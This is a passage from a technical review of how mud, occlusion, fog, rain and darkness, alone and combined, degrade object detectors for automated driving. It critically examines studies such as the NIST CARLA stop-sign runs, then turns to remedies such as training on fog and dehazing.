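Csikor and Hollósi (2026), in *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination*, used a driving simulator to simulate mud on a camera lens. They rendered 7,288 clean images of six street scenes, then made ten muddy versions of each scene, with mud ranging from thin smears to opaque patches. They measured the contamination in each muddy image as the share of pixels whose brightness differed from the clean version by more than a set amount. In their example images, this share ranges from 0.35 to 16.2 per cent.

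They tested several sizes of YOLOv8, YOLO-World, YOLO-NAS, YOLO11, YOLO12 and RT-DETR, all pretrained on COCO and with no further training. For each model they calculated recall, mAP50, mAP50-95 and the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. They then combined the four losses into a robustness index:

RI = 1 − average of (clean score − muddy score) / clean score

A model that lost 10, 12, 15 and 11 per cent on the four measures would have an index of 0.88.

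The index fell as the mud increased. YOLO11 had the highest family average at nearly every level, while YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR also held up well. Within the YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO12 families, the smallest versions lost the most, and medium-sized versions were almost as robust as the largest. Csikor and Hollósi publish the scores only as graphs, so the size of YOLO11's lead is hard to judge.

The detectors rank differently depending on the measure. On the muddy images, RT-DETR and YOLO-NAS had the highest recall among the larger models, but RT-DETR had the lowest F1 scores. It must therefore have returned many false boxes, as it did in Bernotas's tests, though the number again depends on the confidence threshold.

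Robustness dipped sharply at about 12 per cent mud, even though the higher levels had more mud. The randomly placed mud happened to lie closer to the centre of the image at that level. Csikor and Hollósi conclude that mud near the centre does more harm, which is plausible because distant vehicles on the road ahead usually appear there. But the conclusion rests largely on this one dip. Moving the same patch of mud around the image would be a better test.

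In an image 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a car 1.8 metres wide and 50 metres ahead is 20 pixels wide. An opaque patch of 40 by 40 pixels could hide it completely while covering 0.4 per cent of a square image. If the car is stationary and straight ahead, it stays behind the patch as the camera approaches and becomes wider than the patch only at about 25 metres.

An earlier study from the same research centre in Hungary, *Investigating the Impact of Environmental Factors on Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* (2025), added mud and water drops to 558 real street images and compared YOLOv8 through YOLOv12. YOLOv10, which the simulation study left out, had the best precision and F1 scores, but YOLOv12 had slightly higher recall in several of the most severe tests. The study required an IoU of at least 0.80, so its ranking depends heavily on how tightly the boxes fit.

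Its five mud levels are also doubtful, because the researchers set them by varying a probability in their image software. That setting normally controls how many images receive an effect rather than how strong the effect is. If it worked that way here, the lower levels mixed muddy images with clean ones.

### Why random rectangles seem harmless

Lu (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Visual Object Detection Models of Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, simulated occlusion by placing rectangles at random over 5 to 30 per cent of each KITTI image. He tested a YOLO11x model that he had fine-tuned on KITTI and compared the results with those for other kinds of degradation.

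| Change to the image | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.400 |
| Random rectangles | 0.671 | 0.358 |
| Fog | 0.784 | 0.174 |
| Motion blur | 0.701 | 0.112 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.713 | 0.035 |

In Lu's tests, random occlusion reduced recall by only about a tenth, and he concludes that its effect is relatively mild. But precision was lower than under any other condition he tested. In one example, the detector mistook partly covered background for a van. Recall was low even on unchanged images, largely because he required an IoU of at least 0.80 for a match. The same detector had reached an mAP50 of 0.988 in validation, a measure that requires an IoU of only 0.50.

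The small drop in recall understates the effect on the affected objects because it is an average over all objects, including those that no rectangle touched. If rectangles land on 20 out of 100 cars and make the detector miss half of those 20, recall falls by only 10 per cent, about as much as Lu measured.

Random placement also spreads the occlusion evenly over the object, whereas a parked car can hide both of a pedestrian's legs. A rectangle over one corner of a stop sign leaves the word and the other seven corners visible. A branch that covers the same area across the middle could hide the word, which would impair detection more if the detector relies on the lettering.

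Placing the rectangle on the object gives a very different result. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tested this on a network that estimates which way an object is facing. Accuracy fell only from 79.8 to 74.8 per cent as the black rectangle grew to cover 40 per cent of the object's box, but it dropped to 44.0 per cent at 70 per cent coverage and to 20.4 per cent at 80 per cent coverage. Estimating orientation is a different task from detection, but a detector's accuracy could also drop sharply once enough of the object is covered, and an average over mostly uncovered objects would hide that drop.

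The shape of the obstruction matters too. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) placed either solid shapes or scattered marks imitating rain and snow over pictures of vehicles. At about 80 per cent coverage, solid bars lowered a classifier's accuracy by 21.6 percentage points and simulated rain lowered it by 60.2. Bars leave whole strips of the vehicle intact, while scattered marks interrupt nearly every edge. Lu's rectangles are solid, so his results may also be a poor guide to the effects of leafy branches or a lens speckled with mud.

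### What the camera could not have seen

Some delays have nothing to do with the detector. Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign 4 metres to the right of its camera's path. A delivery van taller than the sign stands on the same side of the road, taking up the space from 2 to 4 metres to the right of the path. The front of the van is 6 metres short of the sign. When the camera is d metres from the sign, the line of sight passes the front of the van at a sideways distance from the path of

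4 × (d − 6) / d

At 40 metres from the sign, this gives 3.4 metres, so the line runs through the van. The line clears the van's edge only when the result falls to 2 metres, at 12 metres from the sign. If the detector then reports the sign at 9 metres, the van has hidden the sign for 28 metres and the detector has taken another 3 to report it. A test that included every image from 40 metres onwards would count all 31 metres as detector error.

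At 50 km/h, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs almost 14 metres to stop, so it would overshoot this sign even if it detected the sign and braked instantly.

A better detector helps little here because the sign is partly hidden only briefly. If the sign is 75 cm wide, its first edge appears at 13.4 metres and the whole sign is visible at 11 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers that distance in about a sixth of a second, or five images at 30 per second. A detector that can recognise a half-visible sign does so only about 1 metre earlier than one that needs the whole sign. Behind a moving lorry, partial occlusion can last much longer, so a better detector can help more.

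Small gains can still matter for pedestrians. A person half a metre wide who walks out from behind a van at 1.5 metres per second takes a third of a second to come fully into view. A detector that works when 40 per cent of the person is visible, instead of 80, detects them 0.13 seconds sooner, which gives a car at 50 km/h another 1.9 metres to brake. If the earlier detection lets the car stop just in time, with the later one it would hit the pedestrian at about 18 km/h.

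## What happens when bad weather, poor light and occlusion combine?

Bad conditions often occur together. On a winter evening, a car may approach a stop sign in rain and darkness, with a parked van obstructing the view. Many detector tests change only one condition at a time. Mahin and colleagues, for example, give separate results for fog, rain, snow and night, but none for rain at night. In the NIST study, Vassilev and colleagues combined weather, light and obstacles in a driving simulator and recorded the distance at which five detectors recognised a stop sign.

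### Two thousand drives towards one sign

The simulator, CARLA, is open-source software for testing automated driving. In every run, a car drives straight towards a stop sign at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h), and YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two sizes of DETR and RT-DETR process images from its front camera. Vassilev and colleagues chose a stop sign partly because temporary signs, such as those near roadworks and school buses, may be missing from a vehicle's stored map, so the camera has to find them.

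The first set of runs covers every combination of these settings:

| Setting | Levels |
|---|---|
| Cloud | 0, 33 and 67% |
| Rain | 0, 33 and 67% |
| Fog | 0, 33 and 67% |
| Sun's compass direction | 0, 120 and 240 degrees |
| Sun's height above the horizon | −10, 23 and 57 degrees |
| Obstacle | none, ambulance hiding a little of the sign, ambulance hiding more, fire engine |

Five settings with three levels each and one with four give 3⁵ × 4 = 972 runs. In the case the researchers call "high occlusion", a fire engine stands behind the sign, so it makes the sign harder to pick out from the background but doesn't cover any of it.

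The second set has 1,056 runs. It extends cloud, rain and fog to 100 per cent and adds nine more objects and alterations, including a tree, a pole, bushes, a pedestrian, graffiti and patches designed to fool detectors. It can't include every combination, because even three levels of each weather setting with the nine additions would take 2,187 runs.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a clear-weather baseline and eight difficult runs in detail. They say a large share of all the runs went well but don't give the number. They publish detector-specific results only for YOLOv8 and report that the other detectors showed similar trends, so readers can't use the study to rank YOLO, DETR and RT-DETR.

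### How far away must the car recognise the sign?

A car covers some distance before its brakes come on and more while it is braking. At s km/h with a reaction time of r seconds, it travels s × r / 3.6 metres before braking. Tyres with a friction coefficient f can slow a car by at most f × g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a car moving at v metres per second needs v² / (2fg) metres to stop. With the speed in km/h, the bottom of that fraction becomes 254 × f, which Vassilev and colleagues round to 250 × f:

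stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

For a car at 30 mph and a reaction time of 1 second, this gives:

| Road | f | Reaction distance (m) | Braking distance (m) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.75 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 25.8 |
| Wet asphalt | 0.25 | 13.4 | 37.3 | 50.7 |

The simulated runs use 25.55 metres rather than 25.84. All the distances quoted for these runs end in .55, so 25.55 may be the nearest distance at which a measurement was available.

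The study describes the result as the distance for a comfortable stop, but the calculation assumes that the car uses all its tyres' grip. On the dry road, this means decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop. At a gentler 3 metres per second squared, the car would need about 43 metres. The reaction time of 1 second is for a human driver. The automated vehicles cited in the study averaged 0.82 to 0.93 seconds, which would shorten the stopping distance by 1 to 2.5 metres.

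### One average from five detectors

At each distance, Vassilev and colleagues take the confidence score each detector gives the stop sign, replace any score below 0.20 with zero, and average the five scores. A run passes if this mean reaches 0.75 before the car comes within the stopping distance and doesn't fall below it afterwards, because a vehicle that stops detecting the sign might release its brakes. The researchers chose 0.75 for this scenario and don't present it as a general safety standard.

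Suppose the detectors give scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.95, 0.93 and 0. The mean is 3.66 / 5, or 0.73, so the run fails even though four of the five detectors scored 0.88 or higher. When one detector misses the sign, the other four must average 0.94 for the run to pass. When two miss it, the mean can't exceed 0.60. A failed run therefore doesn't mean that a vehicle using only one of these detectors would have missed the sign.

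The mean also combines scores that DETR and YOLO may scale differently. Suppose both DETRs score the stop sign at 0.98 and the other three detectors score it at 0.60. The mean is 0.752, just enough to pass. Replacing the DETRs with two detectors that also score the sign at 0.60 would lower the mean to 0.60, and the run would fail even though all five detectors had found the sign. The pass mark would be easier to interpret if the researchers had first calibrated each detector's scores.

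### Four runs behind an ambulance

In the baseline run, with clear weather and nothing blocking the sign, the mean passes 0.75 well before the stopping distance and keeps rising. Four of the difficult runs change the weather and light and partly block the sign with the same parked ambulance.

| Run | Cloud (%) | Rain (%) | Fog (%) | Sun's height (degrees) | Mean score at 25.55 m | Distance at which the mean reached 0.75 (m) |
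|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | about 0 | 13.55 |
| 325 | 0 | 67 | 0 | −10 | about 0 | 12.55 |
| 330 | 33 | 67 | 0 | 23 | 0.05 | 11–12 |
| 689 | 67 | 33 | 33 | −10 | about 0 | 11–12 |

All four runs fail by a wide margin, including the one in clear daylight. The ambulance alone delays recognition until the car is at least 12 metres inside its stopping distance. Cloud, rain, fog and darkness together add only about 2 metres to this delay, which the car covers in 0.15 seconds.

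The extra delay makes almost no difference to the outcome. With a reaction time of 1 second, the car travels 13.4 metres before it brakes, so even in clear daylight it would start braking about 15 centimetres before the sign. In the other three runs, it would pass the sign at full speed.

Run 330 took place in daylight and without fog, but it did just as badly as run 689, which Vassilev and colleagues present as evidence that several conditions together make matters worse. Run 330 had twice as much rain, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of fog or darkness. It does show that a run with more bad conditions doesn't necessarily have a longer delay.

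Rain at night also made the mean unstable. In run 325, it rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres, then recovered to 0.75 a metre later. The detectors disagreed strongly over this stretch. A single distance in a table doesn't show this instability, which could matter to software that decides from one image to the next whether to keep braking.

### A tree in a storm

Run 156 has the most extreme weather of the published runs, with full cloud, full rain, 57 per cent fog and the sun 10 degrees above the horizon. A tree also partly covers the sign. At the stopping distance the mean was about 0.70, so the run narrowly failed there. The mean rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres, then dropped well below it, fluctuated, and settled above 0.75 only at about 8 metres.

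Vassilev and colleagues call this a catastrophic degradation. The later swings would justify concern, but the detectors did far better at 25.55 metres than behind the ambulance in clear daylight, when the mean was close to zero. In these runs, the obstruction and its position evidently mattered more than how bad the weather was.

The swings may have little to do with the weather either. As the car approaches, its line of sight to the sign moves across the tree, so branches may cover the lettering at one distance and an edge at another. A run with the same tree in clear weather would show whether the mean still swings, but the researchers don't describe one.

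### Is there any sun glare in these runs?

The other three published runs from the second set use a stop sign with altered contrast, texture and colour.

| Run | Fog (%) | Sun's height (degrees) | Mean score at 25.55 m | Distance at which the mean finally reached 0.75 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 438 | 0 | 75 | 0.40 | about 8 |
| 690 | 0 | −10 | 0.40 | about 8 |
| 842 | 71 | 10 | 0.02 | 11–12 |

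Vassilev and colleagues attribute the poor result in run 690 partly to severe glare from the sun directly ahead of the car. But the sun in that run was at −10 degrees, which is below the horizon, so it couldn't shine into the camera. CARLA may draw a bright sky there anyway, which would be a fault in the simulation rather than a model of glare.

Whatever the picture contains made little difference to the result. Run 438 used a sign with the same alterations under a high sun, and its mean matched that of run 690 at the stopping distance and recovered at the same point. In between, the mean in run 690 briefly reached 0.82, compared with 0.60 in run 438 at the same distance. The altered sign appears to explain most of the failure in both runs.

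The sun in run 842 could in principle cause glare, but the researchers describe its effect as low light and don't report its direction. In run 156, full cloud would have covered the sun. None of the eight runs is therefore a clean test of low-sun glare, and the finding that a "low sun" harms detection should mostly be read as a finding about darkness.

At the stopping distance, the mean for the altered sign was 0.02 in fog, compared with 0.40 in clear air. But it reached 0.75 about 3 or 4 metres earlier in fog than in the clear runs, so whether fog made things worse depends on which distance is used. Because the sign was altered, these results also don't show how fog affects an ordinary one.

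### Two drives on a real road

Vassilev and colleagues also drove a test car towards a real stop sign twice, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. A human driver stayed in control. The formula gives stopping distances of about 6 metres at 10 mph and 20 metres at 25 mph.

On the 10 mph drive, the five detectors' mean confidence reached 0.75 at about 28 metres and stayed high until 12 metres. At about 10 metres it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, the same mean as if one detector gave 0.75 and the other four missed the sign. It returned to 0.75 by 7 metres, just before the stopping distance. The researchers class this as unsafe because the vehicle might stop braking when confidence drops.

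The effect of the detection gap depends on the rest of the vehicle. The driver slowed to about 5 mph, so the gap probably lasted between one and two seconds. Tracking software can keep a sign in memory that long, especially since signs don't move. A planner that acted on each image separately could do worse.

At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign from 39 metres down to the stopping distance, and the mean stayed at zero. It reached 0.75 just before 13 metres. The higher speed may have caused the misses, or the person may have blocked a different part of the view. One drive at each speed is not enough to tell which.

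These drives confirm that a partly hidden sign can cause late or unstable detection outside a simulator. But the researchers report no rain, fog or darkness during either drive, so the drives don't test combined conditions or provide a real comparison for the simulated weather. The researchers acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather effects, doesn't produce photorealistic images and leaves out the motion blur of a real camera. They tested only stop signs, whose fixed shape and colour make them a poor stand-in for pedestrians.

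### When do losses compound?

Two conditions will usually do more harm together than either does alone. This isn't enough to call the effect compounding, which means that the combined loss is greater than the separate losses predict:

excess loss = loss from both together − (loss from the first alone + loss from the second alone)

Losses compound when two conditions together reduce recall by more than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose a detector's recall is 0.70 in clear daylight, 0.60 in daytime fog and 0.50 on a clear night. Fog reduces recall by 0.10 and darkness by 0.20, so recall on a foggy night would be 0.40 if the losses only added up. If recall is actually 0.30, there is an excess loss of 0.10 and the losses compound. If it is 0.45, they don't compound, even though the foggy night is still the worst condition.

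Another reasonable way to predict the combined effect, if fog and darkness cause misses independently, is to multiply the shares of recall that remain under each. Fog leaves 86 per cent of the clear-weather recall and night leaves 71 per cent, so together they should leave 61 per cent, a recall of 0.43. A measured recall of 0.41 would be below the prediction from multiplication but not below the one from addition, so anyone claiming that the effects compound has to specify which prediction they used.

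The combined loss can be smaller than either prediction when both conditions affect the same objects. If fog hides the ten most distant of 100 cars and darkness hides the twenty most distant, the two together may hide only twenty. The loss can be larger than predicted when each condition removes a different clue. For example, darkness may hide a car's outline while a parked van hides its lamps. The detector can find the car with one of these clues missing, but not with both missing.

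A pass mark can make two conditions appear to compound when their effects on the score only add. Suppose the mean score for a stop sign is 0.95 in good conditions, and rain and darkness each lower it by 0.12. The score is then 0.83 with either one alone, which passes, and 0.71 with both, which fails.

### Do the losses compound behind the ambulance?

The four ambulance runs provide half of the comparison the test requires, because they measure the effect of weather and darkness only when the sign is blocked. The mean reached 0.75 at 13.55 metres in clear daylight and at about 11.5 metres in run 689, so the weather and darkness shortened recognition distance by about 2 metres. The losses would compound only if the same conditions shortened it by less than 2 metres when nothing blocked the sign.

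The combined delay from fog and the ambulance seems likely to be smaller than the sum of the separate delays. In clear daylight the detectors recognise an unobstructed sign from well beyond 25 metres, a distance at which fog weakens contrast more because there is more of it between the camera and the sign. According to the fog equation, when visibility is 100 metres, a sign 40 metres away keeps 30 per cent of its contrast and one 13 metres away keeps 68 per cent. The ambulance hides the sign until it is close, which may reduce the damage that fog can do.

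Confirming this requires the result of the run with the same weather and no ambulance. That run is among the 972, because the first set includes every combination, but Vassilev and colleagues don't report its result. Their published results show that the worst conditions together cause severe delays, but not that there is an excess loss.

### What could the other runs settle?

An experiment that covers every combination of its settings is called a full factorial design. Its advantage over changing one factor at a time is easy to underestimate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a worked example with invented data for a sensor's detection distance, y. Each factor x is −1 at its low level and +1 at its high level, and the formula behind the data is

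y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + random noise

Here x₁ is the sideways position of the vehicle ahead, x₂ is its angle, and x₃ is the speed of the car with the sensor. A fourth factor, rain, has no effect. The x₂x₃ term is an interaction, meaning the effect of the angle depends on the speed.

When the speed is low (x₃ = −1), the two terms containing x₂ become −2x₂ + 2x₂ and cancel, so the angle has no effect. When the speed is high, they become −4x₂, and turning the vehicle ahead from its low to its high angle shortens the detection distance by 8. An engineer who starts with every factor low and changes one at a time never tests the angle at high speed and would wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

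In the example, 100 experiments of this kind do not reveal any effect of the angle. A full factorial design with 96 experiments reveals both this effect and the angle's interaction with speed, and its estimates are about a third more precise. It achieves more with slightly fewer experiments because each one contributes to the estimate of every factor.

The first NIST set has the same structure. For fog and the ambulance, 81 runs have neither, 81 have only the thickest fog, 81 have only the ambulance and 81 have both. If D is the average distance at which the mean score reaches 0.75 in each group, then

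excess delay = D(fog only) + D(ambulance only) − D(neither) − D(both)

A positive result would indicate compounding. The same calculation would work for rain and darkness, or for three conditions at once. In some runs the score may never reach 0.75, so an analyst should also compare the mean score at fixed distances.

Vassilev and colleagues instead summarise pairs of weather conditions as heat maps. In the map for fog and the sun's height, YOLOv8's scores vary most in the thickest fog with the sun 10 degrees below the horizon. That would be expected if both conditions were harmful, whether or not they interacted. To find an interaction, the researchers would have to check whether fog increases the spread of scores more at night than by day.

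The spread is also a poor measure of loss because it is small both when all the detectors see a sign and when they all miss it. The score or the recognition distance would be more useful for testing whether the effects compound.

Random variation is another reason not to read much into single runs. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA can behave differently when a user runs the same settings twice. The variation may be small on a fixed route with one sign, but Vassilev and colleagues mention no repeated runs, so a difference of 1 or 2 metres between two of their runs could be due to chance.

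The sun's compass direction should hardly matter when it is below the horizon, so the 324 runs at −10 degrees form 108 groups of three nearly identical runs. The differences within these groups may give a rough idea of the random variation. The researchers have also published their code, so others could run the missing comparisons.

Vassilev and colleagues found that testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since adding one more factor with three levels would turn 972 runs into 2,916. They suggest random sampling, or a search that concentrates on settings known to cause trouble. Such a search is good at finding failures but harder to use for measuring interactions, because it may skip the mild conditions needed for comparison.

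### Rain delays detection and lengthens braking

Two-thirds of the runs in the first set (648) include rain, which in CARLA adds puddles to the road as well as drops in the air and on the camera. Vassilev and colleagues still judge every run by the stopping distance on dry asphalt. A rainy run therefore passes if the detectors recognise the sign at 40 metres, although the researchers' own formula gives a stopping distance of 51 metres on a wet road.

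In run 330, recognition came at 11.5 metres, which is 14 metres too late to stop on a dry road and 39 metres too late on a wet one. Most of the added danger compared with run 117, in clear weather, comes from reduced tyre grip. The wet road lengthened the stopping distance by 25 metres, while the rain and cloud delayed recognition by about 2 metres.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* warns that treating rain and road friction as independent could underestimate the risk of a collision. Rain can both delay detection and make braking less effective. Suppose detection is late on one drive in ten and the road is slippery on one in ten. Both would happen on one drive in a hundred if they were independent, but could happen together on nearly one in ten if rain causes both.

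The figure of 51 metres is uncertain because it assumes a friction coefficient of 0.25, and the study gives a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet and icy asphalt together. A coefficient of 0.5 gives a stopping distance of 32 metres. The longest distance that Vassilev and colleagues mention for a simulated run is 43.55 metres, so their recordings may not start far enough away to apply the wet limit.

### Haze at night and flare on cracked glass

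*Towards Safer Roads* (Nguyen, Tran-Le and colleagues, 2025) tests compounding more directly and on a much larger set of images. It uses about 50,000 road images from the United States, China, India and Germany, with 12 altered versions of each. Eight versions have a single effect: haze, rain, snow, night, sunset, sun flare, raindrops on the windscreen or a cracked windscreen. The other four combine two effects. The researchers ran 12 pretrained detectors, including seven YOLO versions and DETR but not RT-DETR, on all of the images.

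They don't calculate whether the losses compound, but their scores allow the calculation. The table gives losses in mAP50, on a scale of 0 to 100, for YOLOv8-x, which scored 38.4 on the original images. The last column covers all 12 detectors.

| Pair of effects | Loss from first alone | Loss from second alone | Sum | Loss from both | Detectors that lost more than the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
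| Haze and night | 3.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 0 |
| Haze and raindrops | 3.4 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Rain and raindrops | 5.1 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Cracked windscreen and flare | 6.8 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 11 |

Haze and night combined gave most detectors their lowest or second-lowest score, but no detector lost more than the sum of its separate losses. Every detector also scored higher than predicted by multiplying the fractions of its score that it kept under each condition alone. Haze and darkness may hide the same small or faint objects, though Nguyen and colleagues don't report which objects each detector missed.

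Adding the losses from haze and night can fail to predict their combined effect, as DETR's results show. DETR scored 34.9 on the original images and lost 19.0 points in haze and 23.3 at night, which together exceed its original score. Multiplying the original score by the fraction kept in each condition predicts 5.3 on hazy nights, and the actual score was 7.9.

These losses are far larger than YOLO's, and this DETR did reasonably well on the original images, unlike the one that Mahin and colleagues trained. The results would be better evidence that DETR is fragile if the paper's figures for this model were consistent. Its loss in haze is 54 per cent when calculated from its scores, but 19 per cent in a second table.

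Combining the cracked windscreen with flare produced the clearest excess. Ten detectors lost 3 to 6 points more than the sum of their losses from each effect alone, while DETR's loss matched the sum almost exactly. Compounding is plausible because cracks scatter sunlight across the view but have little light to scatter in the dark. The images don't prove it, however, because Nguyen and colleagues made the mixed images more demanding by adding reflections of the flare on the cracks, which neither single-effect version contains.

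An effect may not be equally strong in the images with one effect and the images with several. Eleven of the 12 detectors scored higher on images with haze and raindrops than on images with haze alone. Raindrops don't improve the view, so the haze in the mixed images was probably thinner. The exception, YOLOv11-x, scored 7 points lower, and its score for motorcycles almost halved. No other YOLO version had a similar drop, which suggests an error in that test.

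Combining rain and raindrops produced an excess for all 12 detectors, but it ranged from 0.04 to 1.9 points. A slight difference in the strength of either effect could explain it. Measuring compounding properly would require the same haze, rain or cracks in the single and mixed versions of each photograph.

The haze also differs from real fog. Nguyen and colleagues blended a blurred noise pattern into the image without accounting for distance, so a nearby pedestrian can lose as much contrast as a distant one. None of the four pairs includes a parked vehicle or another road user blocking the view, so the dataset can't be used to test the combination of weather and occlusion found in the NIST runs.

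### When removing one problem changes nothing

*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) measures interactions more directly, in robot-control models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers degraded the camera input in several ways at once and estimated how much removing one problem or two would reduce the risk of failure.

For a model called OpenVLA, correcting the lighting alone lowered the estimated risk of failure by 0.04, and correcting the camera view alone lowered it by 0.19. Correcting both lowered it by 0.86, close to the measured 0.85. These estimates imply that the view problem alone raised the risk by 0.82 (0.86 − 0.04) and the lighting problem alone by 0.67 (0.86 − 0.19). The sum, 1.49, is far more than the 0.86 that both caused together. The losses therefore did not compound by the earlier definition, because either problem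 was usually enough to cause a failure.

A second model, π0.5, behaved differently. Blur reduced its performance the most, and when problems were combined, their effects mostly added together. Combinations may likewise affect YOLO, DETR and RT-DETR in different ways, and averaging over five detectors would hide those differences.

The same problem exists for cars as for robot arms. If an ambulance and thick fog would each delay recognition until the car is too close to stop, removing only the fog from the image won't let it stop in time. Someone testing a fog remedy only on such runs could conclude that it doesn't work, even if it restores detection when the ambulance isn't there.

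## Which remedies recover lost detections?

A remedy can recover a missed object only if a sensor picked up some trace of it. Fog often leaves such a trace, since training on foggy images tripled recall in the thickest fog that Chaar and Weidl tested. Researchers have tried four ways of using these traces: training detectors on degraded images, restoring the image before detection, teaching the network to compute the same internal features in fog as in clear air, and adding a sensor that fog affects less.

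### Training on foggy images

Panwar and colleagues built the FogDrive dataset to compare two remedies, training on fog and image restoration, on identical scenes. It contains 666 driving scenes from the CARLA simulator, each 20 seconds long and half of them at night. Every scene has a clear version and three foggy ones, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The traffic and labels are the same in all four versions, so any difference in detection comes from the fog. The labels cover cars, vans, trucks and buses but not pedestrians or cyclists.

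The researchers fine-tuned one YOLOv8-m on clear scenes and a separate copy on each fog density. The table gives mAP50, and the three middle rows are for restoration methods.

| Method | Clear | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 0.692 | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| The same, after dark channel prior | – | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
| The same, after DehazeFormer | – | 0.585 | 0.501 | 0.327 |
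| The same, after fine-tuned DehazeFormer | – | 0.609 | 0.559 | 0.415 |
| Trained on the same fog | – | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |

Training on the same fog recovered all of the loss at 165 and 100 metres and 89 per cent of it at 50 metres, where recall rose from 0.253 to 0.591. Precision rose too, so the detector didn't gain recall simply by accepting more doubtful boxes.

At 100 metres, the detector scored higher in fog than its clear-trained counterpart did in clear air, which is suspicious because fog can only remove information. Panwar and colleagues suggest that fog fades the background and makes vehicles easier to pick out. The night scenes may also explain the result. If the software added pale fog to dark streets, unlit cars would stand out as silhouettes, but the researchers don't report day and night separately.

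Training on fog is likely to recover less of the lost recall in real fog than in simulated fog, partly because the simulated fog lacks the camera noise that would obscure a faint car. At a visibility of 50 metres, this training recovered 91 per cent of the lost recall in FogDrive but only 63 per cent in Chaar and Weidl's test, which added fog to real photographs.

### One density or several?

Each of these detectors was tested only in the fog density it had trained on, but a vehicle may encounter any density. Panwar and colleagues therefore trained two detectors that output 3D boxes on a mixture of densities. TransFusion-L uses lidar alone, and BEVFusion combines lidar with cameras. In five of six comparisons, training on all three densities gave a higher mAP than training on light or dense fog alone. The exception was BEVFusion in dense fog, where training on dense fog alone worked best.

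The advantage of mixing is less secure than five wins out of six suggests. Two of those wins came from a mixture with three times as many scenes as either single-density set. A smaller mixture, close in size to the single-density sets, beat both of them in four comparisons and lost to the light-fog set in the other two. The larger mixture also did worse than the smaller one in four of the six tests, so some of these differences, mostly one to three points, may be due to chance. Panwar and colleagues still have a reasonable case for mixing as a default, since it needs few or no extra images.

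### How much real data can synthetic fog replace?

Mohamed and Huang's Clear2Fog software turns a clear photograph into a foggy one. A neural network called Depth Pro estimates the distance to every pixel, and the software converts the chosen visibility into an attenuation coefficient. To find the airlight, it samples pixels more than 1,000 metres away, which are usually sky. It keeps their brightness within the range measured in over 2,000 real foggy photographs and discards their colour, because a blue sky would give blue fog. It then applies the fog equation to each pixel.

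The researchers made two foggy versions of 270,000 Waymo images, one with a fixed visibility of 150 metres and one with mixed visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. They report that training a detector on three-quarters of the mixed-visibility images works about as well as training it on all the fixed-visibility ones.

Mixing densities explains only part of this result. When Mohamed and Huang tested Faster R-CNN at 150 metres, it scored 0.311 when trained on three-quarters of the mixed-density images and 0.313 when trained on three-quarters of the fixed-density ones. In three other comparisons, training on the mixed images gave scores 0.004 to 0.005 higher. Adding the last quarter of the fixed-density images raised scores by only 0.004 to 0.007, so even a small benefit from mixing could nearly make up for leaving them out.

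This saving applies only to synthetic images. In real fog, the detectors trained on synthetic fog alone had an mAP of only about 0.06. Mohamed and Huang then trained a COCO-pretrained detector on about 800 real foggy photographs from the Seeing Through Fog dataset, and it reached 0.255 on other photographs from the same dataset. Training on these photographs gave a much higher mAP in real fog than training on 270,000 synthetic images, although the detector also adapted to that dataset's camera and roads.

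Pretraining on synthetic fog before training on real photographs at first lowered the score, to between 0.236 and 0.249. With a learning rate ten times higher, pretraining instead raised the score slightly, to 0.261 with Clear2Fog and 0.267 with an older set of foggy KITTI images. It is hard to attribute this gain to the fog, because Mohamed and Huang don't report how the detector performs at the higher learning rate without synthetic pretraining, or whether pretraining on clear Waymo images would work as well.

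Training only on fog also has a cost on clear roads, as their mAP scores with the full training sets show.

| Detector | Training images | Clear | Synthetic fog, 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | clear | 0.335 | 0.264 |
| Faster R-CNN | mixed fog | 0.308 | 0.319 |
| YOLOX-S | clear | 0.268 | 0.232 |
| YOLOX-S | mixed fog | 0.245 | 0.260 |

After training on fog, Faster R-CNN's score rose by 0.056 in fog and fell by 0.027 in clear air. A vehicle that always used the fog-trained version would score higher on average only if at least about a third of its driving were in fog. Including clear images in the training set should reduce the loss in clear air, but neither of these studies tested that. Switching between detectors, as Chaar and Weidl propose, avoids the loss only if the vehicle can detect fog. Repeated retraining can also erase robustness gained earlier, as it did for the racing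 team's cone detector in snow.

### Removing fog from the image

Dehazing software tries to reverse the fog equation. If it knows the airlight A and the transmission t at a pixel, it can calculate the original brightness J from the foggy one, I:

J = A + (I − A) / t

In the earlier example of a pedestrian 25 metres away at a visibility of 25 metres, t is 0.05 and the airlight is 220. The coat has a brightness of 211 and the wall behind it 215. The formula recovers their clear-air values, 220 − 9/0.05 = 40 for the coat and 220 − 5/0.05 = 120 for the wall. But it multiplies errors by 20. If noise raises the coat from 211 to 213, the result is 80 instead of 40.

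Dehazing amplifies contrast and noise equally, so it adds no information about a pedestrian. It can still help a detector trained on clear images by making the input look more like those images.

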